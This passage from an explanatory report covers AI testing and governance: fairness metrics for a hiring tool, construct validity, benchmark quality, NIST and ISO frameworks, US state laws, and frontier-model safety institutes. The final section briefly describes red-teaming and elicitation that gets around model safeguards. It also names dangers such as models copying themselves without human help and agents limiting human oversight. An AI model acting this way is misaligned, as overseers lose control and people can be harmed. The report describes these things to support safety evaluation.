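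IMDA and the foundation did not ask to see the test results, so the pilot is evidence of how firms test their products, not of how safe those products are. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) draws on the pilot and on comments from more than 60 companies. It remains voluntary guidance, although the pilot's participants had also asked for industry standards on what to test and how, and for a scheme to accredit testers.

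### A hiring tool, worked through

Such a standard would have to settle choices such as the metric and the pass mark, as one product in the pilot shows. Mind Interview, a Taiwanese company, sells a tool that scores job applicants' answers to three interview questions. *Fairly AI x Mind* (AI Verify Foundation, 2025) describes how the testing firm Fairly AI checked the tool for bias using the impact ratio, which compares how well two groups fare. The firm set the pass mark at 0.8, following the American four-fifths rule, under which a group's selection rate should be at least four-fifths of the highest group's rate. The foundation published the method but no results.

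Suppose a hiring tool selects 100 of 500 applicants in group A and 30 of 200 in group B. The calculation goes like this:

1. The selection rates are 100/500 = 20% and 30/200 = 15%.
2. The impact ratio is 0.15/0.20 = 0.75, which is below 0.8.
3. To allow for chance, take the natural logarithm of the ratio, which is −0.288. Its standard error is √(1/30 − 1/200 + 1/100 − 1/500) = 0.191.
4. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from −0.661 to 0.086.
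5. Converting back from logarithms gives a range from about 0.52 to 1.09.

The tool fails on the simple ratio, but the data are compatible both with a tool that selects group B at half the rate of group A and with one that slightly favours group B. If it had selected two more people from group B, the ratio would have been exactly 0.8 and the tool would have passed.

A standard that only requires the tool not to discriminate leaves all of this open. It has to specify the metric, because the same results can look nearly equal on one metric and much less equal on another. The tool rejects 80% of group A and 85% of group B, so the ratio of rejection rates is 0.94, but the ratio of acceptance rates (15% to 20%) is 0.75.

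The standard also has to set a threshold and specify who must prove what. Because the interval runs from 0.52 to 1.09, a regulator can't show that the true ratio is below 0.8, and the company can't show that it is above 0.8. Proving that a tool with these selection rates is below 0.8 would take about 23,500 applicants. A small employer could fail a strict test even if its tool selected exactly 20% of both groups, because with 700 applicants the interval would start at 0.72. A standard therefore needs a minimum sample size, and another kind of check for employers who will never reach it.

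Finally, someone has to decide which people a metric includes. *Responsible AI*, a page by the hiring software company Eightfold AI about its own audit, gives an impact ratio of 0.990 for women compared with men, based on real interviews with 395 women and 1,250 men. The calculation leaves out another 1,235 applicants, 43% of the total, who had not stated their gender. There were too few real data on race, so a language model played the candidates in artificial interviews, with names chosen to suggest each group. A company that makes these choices itself has a lot of influence over the result, though the choices are not necessarily improper.

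### When a second metric disagrees

The hiring example so far has ignored whether the applicants could do the job. Suppose an expert panel reviews all 700 and judges 200 people in group A and 60 in group B to be qualified. The results might look like this:

| | Group A | Group B | Ratio of B to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected, of all applicants | 100 of 500 (20%) | 30 of 200 (15%) | 0.75 |
| Selected, of qualified applicants | 80 of 200 (40%) | 24 of 60 (40%) | 1.00 |
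| Selected, of unqualified applicants | 20 of 300 (6.7%) | 6 of 140 (4.3%) | 0.64 |

The second row measures equal opportunity, which means that qualified people have the same chance of being selected in each group. The tool is perfectly fair on that metric. The third row shows that unqualified people in group A are selected more often than unqualified people in group B. An employer could truthfully report any one of these rows.

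Equal opportunity looks like the better metric for a job, but it relies on the panel's judgment of who is qualified, so a biased panel can make a biased tool look fair. If the panel overlooked 20 good applicants in group B and the tool rejected all of them, then the tool selected 24 of 80 qualified people in that group, or 30%, and the ratio drops from 1.00 back to 0.75.

A similar dispute arose over COMPAS, software that American courts used to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend. Jacobs and Wallach (2019) recount in *Measurement and Fairness* that an investigation found the software wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants. Its maker, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both groups. Both sides had their numbers right, and researchers then proved that a system like COMPAS can't satisfy both definitions of fairness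 when the groups reoffend at different rates. Jacobs and Wallach argue that the two sides disagreed about what fairness is, and that putting the argument in mathematical terms hid it from the people it affected most. If they are right, a technical committee that picks a fairness metric for a standard is making a political choice.

The same metric can measure different things depending on which candidates are used. Fairly AI tested Mind Interview's tool with artificial candidates who differed in sex and race but gave identical answers. This shows whether the tool reacts to a candidate's sex or race, but not whether it gives lower scores to a way of speaking that is more common in one group, because every candidate spoke the same words. The impact ratio for a real pool of applicants would reflect that penalty, but also any real differences in their answers. A tool could therefore pass the 0.8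 threshold with one set of candidates and fail it with the other.

### Whether a test measures what it claims to

Psychologists use the term construct validity for the degree to which a test measures what it claims to measure. A construct, such as intelligence, fairness or safety, can't be observed directly, so testers have to infer it from something they can observe. Jacobs and Wallach brought the idea into the debate on AI fairness. They argue that many harms that people blame on biased algorithms come from a mismatch between the construct and what was actually measured.

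Their clearest case comes from American health care. Hospitals looked for the patients who most needed extra care by using models that predicted each patient's future costs as a stand-in for need. But Black patients often had less access to care, so they cost less than white patients who were equally ill. Only 18% of the patients one model selected for extra care were Black. The model could have predicted costs perfectly and still done this, so testing its accuracy would not have exposed the problem.

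Jacobs and Wallach first ask whether a measurement is reliable, meaning that it stays about the same when the construct has not changed. A New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience scored 6 out of 100 for effectiveness one year and 96 the next, which makes the score hard to believe in either year. They then divide construct validity into seven aspects:

| Aspect | Question to ask | Example |
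|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the results look plausible? | Teachers' scores that swing wildly do not |
| Content | Does the measure cover the whole construct and nothing else? | Counting arrests misses crimes without an arrest and includes false arrests |
| Convergent | Does it agree with other good measures? | A teacher with excellent reviews received a low score |
| Discriminant | Does it pick up something else by accident? | Care costs partly reflected access to care, and so race |
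| Predictive | Does it predict related facts that it did not use? | Patients with equal predicted costs were not equally healthy |
| Hypothesis | Does it support what researchers already believe? | Low income goes with poor health, but not for students from wealthy families |
| Consequential | What happens once people use it? | Teachers began "teaching to the test" |

They argue that validity is a matter of degree. This makes it hard to write into a standard, because a conformity assessment must end in a yes or a no. The practical answer may be to require more evidence of validity where a wrong result would do more harm. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies the same framework to language models used as judges, where an invalid judge could distort every score it gives.

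The hospital tool in Singapore's pilot shows how easily content validity can fail. A standard metric for summaries gives equal weight to each important fact in the original, but in a colonoscopy report, a wrong polyp count may make the whole summary useless. The testers worked with a doctor and checked the extracted facts separately, then compared the tool's advice with what medical guidelines would recommend on those facts. This took more effort but came much closer to measuring what a patient would care about.

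### How good the benchmarks are

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how well researchers handle these problems when they build benchmarks for language models. They started with 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and screening with a language model cut them to 522. A team of 29 experts read those papers and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each, a reviewer answered 21 questions about what the benchmark was supposed to measure, the tasks, the scoring and the claims.

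About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. The contested terms include "harmlessness", which is a concern for anyone writing safety standards around it. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence that their benchmark was valid. Only 16.0% used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare results, so most would have reported the hiring tool's 0.75 without the interval.

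For the 46 papers that two reviewers assessed, agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review's exact percentages are therefore uncertain, though it would take a lot of disagreement to turn 16% into a majority. Bean and colleagues also left out benchmarks that companies had released without peer review, so the figures may not apply to the tests that frontier developers write for themselves.

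Some of the faults are easy to miss. Questions from a mathematics exam that bans calculators use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a high score doesn't predict how a model will handle awkward numbers. GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, is a fairly good measure of school mathematics according to the review, but its creators also presented it as a probe of "informal reasoning", which is a broader claim. Models also did markedly worse on new problems of the same kind written by other researchers, probably because the original problems were in the training data.

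### What an imperfect metric can still do

Rough metrics can still be useful. AI Verify Foundation acknowledges that tests like those on the hiring tool cannot eliminate risk, but says they let a company compare its system with its own past results and with off-the-shelf models. This limited claim seems right. A bathroom scale that reads two kilos too heavy can still be used to detect weight gain. Similarly, if the hiring tool's impact ratio fell from 0.95 to 0.60 after an update, the company should investigate, even if nobody can agree on the best definition of fairness.

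The comparison works only while the error stays the same. The health care models were wrong by different amounts for Black and white patients, so a hospital that compared two of them on accuracy would have chosen the better predictor of costs, which was perhaps the worse one for patients. The error also changes once people have a reason to raise the score. A model that has seen the test problems in training will appear to improve when it hasn't. Similarly, schools in Jacobs and Wallach's account learned to manipulate their teachers' ratings. Bean and colleagues recommend keeping some of the questions secret, which helps. Comparisons also need error bars, because a hiring tool's rise from 0.75 to 0.80 might be due entirely to two applicants.

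For these reasons, rough metrics are most useful to a company monitoring its own system. They are less useful to a buyer comparing suppliers, because the suppliers may have used different data and judges. Setting a legal pass mark is the most demanding use of a metric, because it requires evidence that a certain test score corresponds to an acceptable amount of harm in real use. For a hiring tool, that would mean finding out how well the rejected applicants would have done the job, which employers almost never learn.

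## The first auditable frameworks: NIST and ISO, from 2023

Testing an AI system does little good unless someone has decided who runs the tests, what result is acceptable and what happens after a bad one. In 2023 standards bodies published two frameworks for organising that work. The US standards agency NIST released its AI Risk Management Framework in January as voluntary guidance, and organisations don't have to prove that they follow it. ISO/IEC 42001, a management-system standard that outside auditors can certify companies against, came out in December. Under both, the organisation decides how much risk it will accept, so outsiders can learn only a limited amount about safety from knowing that it follows either one.

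### The NIST framework

Congress called for the framework in a 2020 Act. NIST issued a request for information, published several drafts for comment and held multiple workshops before settling the text, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework*. Much of the framework resembles earlier tools. Under NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), organisations record a system's intended purposes and users, as they would on a model card. They also bring in assessors who did not build the system, much as Raji and colleagues had proposed. The Core lists "construct validation", the problem that Jacobs and Wallach raised, among the things to document when planning tests.

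The work falls under four functions. Govern applies to the whole organisation, and the other three mostly to particular AI systems.

| Function | What the organisation does | One subcategory, in short |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Sets policies, assigns responsibility and trains staff | Executives take responsibility for decisions about AI risks (Govern 2.3) |
| Map | Works out what the system is for and whom it could affect | The organisation determines and documents its risk tolerances (Map 1.5) |
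| Measure | Tests for the risks it has mapped, before launch and regularly afterwards | Experts who did not build the system take part in regular assessments (Measure 1.3) |
| Manage | Ranks the risks, treats them and responds to incidents | Staff can switch off a system that departs from its intended use (Manage 2.4) |

The functions contain 72 subcategories, each a short description of something that should be true of the organisation or the system. Under Measure 2.6, one of the more demanding, the organisation regularly evaluates the system for the safety risks it has mapped. It has to show that the system is safe, that it can fail safely when pushed beyond what it knows, and that its "residual negative risk does not exceed the risk tolerance". But the organisation sets that tolerance itself, under Map 1.5. If one hospital tolerates one dangerous error in 10,000 AI summaries of medical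 reports and another tolerates one in 100, both can satisfy Measure 2.6, provided each documents its limit and stays within it.

Parts of the framework are fairly easy to check. After mapping the risks, an organisation should know enough to make a first decision about whether to build or deploy the system, and an outsider could ask to see the record of that decision. Measure 1.1 has organisations write down the risks they will not or cannot measure, which is valuable because readers of a report full of test results can easily miss what nobody tested. However, NIST does not intend the framework as a checklist, and organisations may choose which categories to apply. A company that says it follows the framework could therefore have a full risk programme or have done very little.

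In July 2024 NIST added a profile that applies the framework to generative AI. It describes 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, including confabulation (NIST's word for hallucination) and easier access to information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It suggests more than 200 actions and ties each to a subcategory of the framework. This makes the framework more concrete, but the profile sets no pass marks either.

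As of late 2026, NIST is revising the framework, and version 1.0 remains current. The revision is partly political, since the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. Version 1.0 has a category on diversity and inclusion and a subcategory on environmental impact, so the changes could go beyond a few words. Meanwhile, NIST has kept adding to the framework, and in April 2026 it released a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure. It has also drafted a profile on cybersecurity and AI under a separate framework, and Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity framework profile for Artificial Intelligence* records that the consultation closed on 30 January 2026.

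### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

ISO/IEC 42001 covers similar ground in a form that suits an auditor. Its requirements use the word "shall", and a company that wants a certificate has to meet all of them. They are in clauses 4 to 10, which follow the same outline as ISO's standards for quality and information security:

- Clause 4, context: the company decides which of its activities and AI systems the management system covers.
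- Clause 5, leadership: top management adopts an AI policy and assigns responsibilities.
- Clause 6, planning: the company sets its risk criteria, assesses risks, chooses how to treat them, and plans how to assess the effects of its systems on people and society.
- Clause 7, support: it provides skilled staff, money and controlled documents.
- Clause 8, operation: it carries out the assessments and treatments it has planned.
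- Clause 9, performance evaluation: it audits itself, and management reviews the results.
- Clause 10, improvement: it corrects what went wrong and deals with the cause.

An annex adds 38 controls, which are specific measures for treating risks. They cover nine areas, including data, impact assessment, the system's life cycle and relations with suppliers. Unlike the clauses, the controls are partly optional. The company first uses its risk assessment to decide which controls it needs, then checks them against the annex to make sure it has not overlooked any. It then writes a statement of applicability, which lists the controls it needs and gives reasons for including or excluding each one. For example, a shop that buys a finished chatbot could reasonably exclude the controls on preparing training data, but a firm that trains its own models would struggle to justify doing so.

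The statement is more informative than the certificate, because two certified companies may have adopted different controls. But companies usually advertise the certificate, and a customer may have to ask for the statement and sign a confidentiality agreement to read it.

ISO/IEC 42005, published in May 2025, gives guidance on the impact assessments that ISO/IEC 42001 requires. It covers when to carry one out, whom to involve, what to record about the data and the intended uses, and how to consider foreseeable misuse. Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment covers most of the same topics, but its questionnaire produces a score that triggers set rules, whereas a company using ISO/IEC 42005 decides for itself what its findings mean. Because the document is guidance, companies cannot get a certificate for following it.

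### One control, from text to evidence

Control A.6.2.4, for example, requires the organisation to define and document how it will verify and validate an AI system, and to specify the criteria for using those measures. For the maker of the hiring tool in the earlier example, this could mean a two-page test plan. The plan might require staff to calculate the impact ratio on at least 2,000 past applications before each release, and to hold back any version that scores below 0.8.

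To find out whether staff follow the plan, the auditor would probably pick several releases and look for:

- a version of the plan dated before the test
- a description of the applications used, and the result
- the name of the person who approved the release, and evidence of their authority to refuse it
- for any version that failed, a record of what the company did next

The auditor would also interview the person who ran the test, since people who have only read a procedure tend to describe it differently from people who use it. If a version was released untested, the auditor records a nonconformity (a failure to meet a requirement). The auditor does not normally rerun the test.

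An auditor who checks only a sample of releases can miss skipped tests. If the company released 40 versions in a year and skipped the test on four of them, an auditor who picked five releases at random would have about a 57% chance of seeing only complete records.

The bigger limit is that the company chooses the number in the plan. If it had written 0.6 instead of 0.8, the tool with a ratio of 0.75 would have passed, and the auditor would have found the paperwork equally in order. If the company's AI policy promises to meet the American four-fifths rule, the auditor can legitimately report a criterion of 0.6 as a finding because it contradicts the policy. But an auditor can't fail a company merely for accepting more risk than the auditor would.

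### How a company gets certified

A commercial certification body carries out the audit, generally in these steps:

1. The company and the certification body agree on the scope, and the body works out how many days the audit needs.
2. In stage 1, auditors read the main documents, including the statement of applicability, and judge whether the company is ready.
3. In stage 2, they interview staff and check samples of records against the standard and the company's own rules.
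4. They report any nonconformities. A major one, such as having no impact assessments at all, blocks the certificate until the company has fixed it and the auditors have confirmed the fix. For a minor one, an acceptable plan is enough.
5. Someone at the certification body who took no part in the audit decides whether to grant the certificate, which lasts three years. Auditors return every year for a shorter check, and carry out a fuller audit before renewal.

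Auditors need some knowledge of AI to do this well. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for certification bodies, including how competent their auditors must be and how long an audit should take. When they issued certificates in the first year and a half, certification bodies had no international standard for auditors' competence in AI and worked mainly from general rules for auditing any management system.

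### What a certificate proves

A certificate is decent evidence that a company has a process for managing AI risks and, in the records the auditors sampled, followed it. ISO/IEC 42001 requires repeated risk assessment, so a company that assessed risks only once, as the teams CSIRO interviewed typically did, would struggle to pass stage 2 of the audit. Outside auditors also return each year to check.

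An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't prove that any particular product is safe. It covers only the activities within the agreed scope, so a large company might certify one business unit and leave out its riskiest system. The company also sets its own risk criteria, subject to the law. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained a certificate. This supports the company's claim to manage AI risks systematically, but it isn't evidence of whether one of its models would help someone make a pathogen.

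Defenders of process standards reply that a single document has to serve very different users. NIST designed its framework for organisations of any size, in any sector, and for any use. A common pass mark would make little sense for a shop's chatbot, a hospital's summaries and a hiring tool. Testers in Singapore's pilot had trouble with off-the-shelf benchmarks, which supports this argument. Fixed tests also go out of date, while a requirement to keep reviewing the metrics can remain useful through several generations of models.

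This is a good argument for letting the organisation choose the test, but a weaker one for letting it choose the limit, since a regulator could cap the harm, as in aviation, and let companies work out how to stay below the cap. It is weakest for severe risks from frontier models, where the harm would be much the same whichever company's model caused it. The ease of updating also has a drawback, because a revision can follow a change of government as well as new evidence, as the AI Action Plan's instructions to NIST show.

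Most of the evidence on whether certified companies cause less harm comes from older standards for quality, safety and the environment.

### Who checks the checkers

The company chooses and pays its certification body, which gives the body a reason to be lenient. The usual safeguard is accreditation, in which a national body such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service assesses certification bodies and can withdraw its approval. Certification bodies also may not advise a client on building the management system they will audit. But firms can generally sell "AI audits" without accreditation, and many assurance services, such as bias tests and red-teaming, are not management-system audits.

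The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted more than 524 companies in Britain's wider AI assurance market, which added about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. The department estimated that this figure could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption came down. That would require growth of about 30% a year for 11 years, so it is better read as an ambition than a forecast. Independent firms, which assure other companies' systems, made up a relatively small part of the market.

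The roadmap identified four weaknesses. Buyers couldn't easily judge the quality of an assurance service, because assurance standards were still immature. Too few people combined the technical, legal and ethical skills required. Assurance firms often couldn't get enough information about the systems they were assessing, because developers worried about security and trade secrets. And there was too little research into new methods of assurance. The lack of information seems to me the hardest weakness for the market to fix, because even a better-trained auditor learns little from a developer that withholds its records.

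The government considered three ways to raise the quality of assurance work: certifying or registering individual professionals, certifying the methods they use, and accrediting the firms. It decided to begin with the professionals because the other two options depend on agreed standards for the work. It planned to bring together a consortium to write a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and advice on sharing information. A certification or registration scheme might follow. It also promised an £11 million fund for new assurance methods. GOV.UK now marks the roadmap as a paper from Keir Starmer's government, which ended in 2026. The roadmap created no legal duties, so a later government could drop its plans without going to Parliament.

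On 9 September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two bills on AI auditing. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) describes the first, SB 813, as a framework for independent organisations that can assess AI systems and models. The second, AB 1405, requires a state agency to set up a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), unregistered people may not carry out "covered" audits from that date. These audits assess the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law.

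OpenAI supported both bills. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because California would have its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing. The objection has some merit, since an auditor who already meets ISO/IEC 42006 might have to qualify again. But accreditation is voluntary in most of this market, and a register lets the state exclude unregistered auditors.

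### When a law gives credit for following a framework

A voluntary framework can have legal effect without becoming compulsory. A legislature can outlaw some harm and treat companies more leniently if they followed the framework. In the EU, a company that follows harmonised standards is presumed compliant. Some American states have tried a looser version, in which following the framework helps a company defend itself.

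Colorado was the first to pass a broad law of this kind, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024). It required developers and deployers to take reasonable care with high-risk AI systems used in important decisions, such as those about jobs, housing and loans. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) explains that a deployer could demonstrate this care by maintaining a risk management programme consistent with NIST's framework.

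The Act also contained an affirmative defence, which let a company escape liability even if it had broken the law. According to the insurance publisher IRMI, the company had to discover the violation through feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, cure it, and otherwise comply with a recognised framework. The Act named both NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001. An ISO certificate would have been useful evidence of compliance. Compliance with NIST's framework would have been harder to prove, since NIST lets organisations choose among the categories and nobody certifies the result.

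No court tested the defence, because the Act never took effect. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it, and on 24 April 2026 the US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. LawFuel reports that this was the first time the federal government had sought to invalidate a state AI law. Three days later a federal magistrate judge paused enforcement, and on 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a law replacing the Act.

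### Texas: a defence in force

Since 1 January 2026, defendants in Texas have been able to use compliance with an AI risk management framework as part of a legal defence. Under the Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), a court may not find a defendant liable if it discovers its own violation through an internal review process and "substantially complies" with the most recent version of NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised risk management framework for AI. The statute also protects defendants that discover their violations in certain other ways. ISO/IEC 42001 would presumably qualify as a recognised framework, though the statute does not name it.

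The defence gives companies only a limited incentive to follow a framework, because a company that finds the violation through its own testing or a customer complaint gets the same protection without following one. The law is also hard to break by accident. For example, it prohibits developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and a disparate impact alone is not enough to demonstrate that intent. A hiring tool with an impact ratio of 0.75 would therefore not violate this provision because of the ratio alone. Even after a violation, the attorney general must give the company 60 days to fix it before suing. The penalties for violations that cannot be cured are substantial, at $80,000 to $200,000 each.

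Because the Texas defence refers to the "most recent version" of NIST's generative AI profile, the conditions for the defence change if NIST rewrites the profile, without a vote in the Texas legislature. Schiff's objection to handing detailed decisions to technical bodies applies here, with the difference that the White House can instruct NIST.

### Colorado: from risk programmes to individual rights

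The Colorado General Assembly's replacement law, *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), mentions neither NIST nor ISO. It drops the requirements for risk management programmes and impact assessments, along with the affirmative defence. From 1 January 2027, a company that uses automated technology to materially influence an important decision must tell people beforehand. If the outcome is bad for someone, the company has 30 days to explain the decision and the technology's part in it. The person can then correct wrong data and ask for a human review, "to the extent commercially reasonable".

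The law defines that review in more detail than most frameworks do. The reviewer must be trained, have authority to change the decision, consider the available primary evidence and not default to the system's output. For a rejected job applicant, the reviewer would have to read the application itself. Almost every list of good practice includes human oversight, and this law describes it precisely enough for an investigator to check. The law is narrower than the old Act but has stricter requirements for human review.

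Enforcement may be limited at first. Legislators gave the state's law department $46,190 for the first year, assuming it would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee. Until 2030, the attorney general must generally give companies 60 days to fix a violation that can be fixed, unless they broke the law knowingly or repeatedly.

The detailed rules were still in draft in the autumn. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that companies would see the final rules only shortly before they had to comply. The attorney general had promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw pointed out that this promise does not bind future enforcement, and asked for at least twelve months to comply after publication. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act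 Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) had warned in May that xAI's lawsuit could delay the new law as well. On 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, still gave 1 January as the starting date.

Goodwin, a law firm that advises companies on compliance, expects companies in Colorado to keep using the frameworks anyway. The new law divides liability for discrimination between developer and deployer according to their relative fault, and generally voids contracts that shift one side's share to the other. Both therefore have a reason to test their systems and keep records, in case they have to show that they took care. Goodwin has an interest in this conclusion, but the reasoning is plausible. In a lawsuit over the hiring tool, the developer would want to produce a dated test plan and its results. The applicant's lawyer could use the same documents to ask why the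 company had chosen 0.6.

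## Government institutes that test the most capable models, from 2023

A government needs test results to learn whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, but companies have a commercial interest in the results of their own tests. Starting in 2023, several governments set up institutes to run such tests themselves. These institutes now produce some of the best public evidence on what frontier models can do. The British and American institutes still depend on developers for access to unreleased models, and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) said in 2024 that its science was not yet mature enough to certify a model as safe.

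### A menu of company practices

The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) came out on 27 October, a few days before the government hosted an international AI Safety Summit. It describes nine processes that some frontier developers already used or that academics and civil society groups were considering. Six came from promises that leading companies had made that July, including letting outsiders test models and protecting the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could copy and run. The government also suggested watching for misuse after release and checking training data for material that could give a model dangerous abilities.

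The remaining process, "responsible capability scaling", went furthest beyond earlier practice. A company decides in advance how much risk it will accept from stronger models, what it will do at each level of risk, and when it will stop. Unlike most earlier impact assessments, this process starts from what a model can do. A model's capabilities matter even if the company never releases it, because someone might steal it.

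The government did not require or suggest any particular combination of processes. It said companies should write thresholds so that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model has reached them. It doubted that anyone could yet write tests that would reliably detect every risk. It therefore advised companies to consider wider evidence, such as expert forecasts, and to set early "buffer" thresholds. For example, if a company thinks a model that can solve 80% of a set of laboratory problems would be dangerous, it might act at 60%, in case the next version improves suddenly.

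In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish safety frameworks of this kind, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds. The commitments were voluntary and carried no penalty. Four more companies joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, counted twelve published frameworks by December 2025. That left eight of the twenty signatories without one, including Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer now called Z.ai.

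### What a safety framework contains

Every framework in METR's original survey of August 2024 used capability thresholds, meaning specific abilities that would make a model much more dangerous. Examples are helping to develop biological weapons, carrying out cyber-attacks, copying itself without human help and automating AI research. For a biological risk, a fairly complete framework would have these parts:

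- Threshold: the company names the dangerous ability, such as giving someone with basic training in biology the help they would need to make a known pathogen.
- Tests: it describes how it will look for that ability, and how often.
- Safeguards: it lists what it must have in place before it releases a model that reaches the threshold, perhaps filters on certain biology questions and tighter security around the weights.
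- Remaining risk: it assesses the model again with the safeguards on, because they may work less well than planned.
- Stopping: it states when it would delay a release or pause training.
- Accountability: it says who makes these decisions, who reviews them, and what the company will tell governments and the public.

As under ISO/IEC 42001, the company chooses the limit and judges whether it has kept to it. But a framework publicly commits the company to looking for a named danger. If the framework lists pathogens and the company then releases a model without mentioning them, outsiders can notice. The wording can still be vague. The UK government's own example of something to avoid is a system that "significantly increases the risk of cyberattacks or fraud", and observers could disagree about whether a system does that unless someone defines a test for "significantly".

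Researchers at the University of Oxford compared company frameworks with international standards. They found that the standards were systematic but abstract and slow, while the frameworks were specific but uneven.

ISO/IEC 42001 fits the first description well. Its clauses cover every step, but the company must work out for itself that pathogens belong on its list of risks. The standard for its auditors appeared 19 months later. Over roughly the same period, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best models went from completing cyber tasks suited to someone with under a year's experience to completing some that typically need more than ten years' experience.

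A developer can update its framework within days of learning about a new danger, but it can loosen the framework just as quickly. It would be sensible to combine the order of steps and the outside audit from the standards with the dangers named in the frameworks. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models partly does this, but someone would still have to run the tests.

### Why governments test for themselves

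AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in October 2024, gives several reasons for testing by someone other than the developer. An independent tester has fewer conflicts of interest, including over which risks to examine, and may find weaknesses that the company missed and can then fix. A government that tests models also learns early what is coming and can prepare. A state body can also use secret information. For example, a company writing a chemical weapons test probably doesn't know what a particular terrorist group has tried and failed to do, but an intelligence agency might.

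Other governments followed Britain. The American institute founded an international network in November 2024, and NIST's *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations* lists the network's members as government bodies from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

The main difficulty in testing models before release is getting access to them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in unreleased models, but note that it relies on companies' goodwill because it has no legal power to make them share a model. Whether it should have that power came under debate in 2026. The American institute also works through voluntary agreements. A developer that disliked an institute's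 results could refuse to share its next model, which gives the institute a reason to be tactful in public.

The institutes can test an open-weight model without permission, because its developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. But they can only do this after the release, when the developer can no longer take the model back.

### How an institute assesses a model

AISI has mainly tested models that seem likely to match or beat the best existing ones. It can use the computing power used in training as a rough guide, and accepts that this could miss other risky systems. It then focuses on risks where the harm could be greatest, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, and agents whose actions limit human oversight.

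For each risk, the testers try to work out how a model's capabilities could lead to real-world harm. If the concern is amateur attackers, the prompts should be ones an amateur would write, and testers could take them from recorded sessions with beginners. Testing directly whether a model can help cause large-scale harm would be dangerous, so the testers use safer tasks that need similar skills. Experts then have to check that these tasks are a fair substitute, which is again the problem of construct validity.

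Developers often give an institute little time before a release. In 2024 AISI was piloting three tiers of testing, in which a worrying result at one tier leads to the next:

| Tier | Main methods | Time for the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated questions and tasks | A few days |
| Standard | Custom prompting, new attacks on safeguards, some work by experts | One to two weeks |
| Elevated | Full expert red-teaming, sometimes a trial with human participants | Several weeks |

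Testing in tiers saves effort, but if the light tests miss a dangerous ability, nobody runs the better ones. AISI treated this as an open scientific question and described the tiers as an ideal it was still working towards.

The automated tests include open-ended questions, which a language model grades using marking guides written by experts. They also include "capture the flag" tasks, in which an agent has to find a "flag" hidden in a target computer system. These are easy to score because the agent either finds the flag or doesn't. Harder tests link many steps into a simulated cyber-attack. In spring 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of these simulated attacks.

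In red-teaming, specialists question the model at length and follow up on what they find. They may work through a set scenario, such as the stages of a particular crime, or start with a broad goal like "make a lot of money" and see how far the model gets. This reveals much more than asking a list of questions, but testers usually try each scenario only once, so they can't tell how often the model would give the same help.

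A model may do poorly on a test only because the testers didn't try hard enough. They therefore improve the prompts, give the model tools, train it further on similar tasks and get around its safeguards. This process, called elicitation, can make a large difference to the result. AISI found in 2026 that letting agents use more computing power changed their measured abilities, and even how fast the most capable models seemed to be improving. A company that used little computing power in its tests could honestly report that its model had stayed below a threshold, when a patient attacker would get it to perform well above that threshold. Testers can also overestimate a model if they tune it on the test questions, so AISI uses one set of tasks for elicitation and another for the final score.

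### What to compare a model with

A model's test score is hard to interpret without a baseline. Answering half the questions about a laboratory procedure correctly is alarming if trained biologists manage 40%, but much less so if they manage 95%. AISI compares models with experts or beginners, depending on the risk, and with other leading models. The human baseline can change considerably with the time limit evaluators set and whether they allow internet access or pay participants for doing well.

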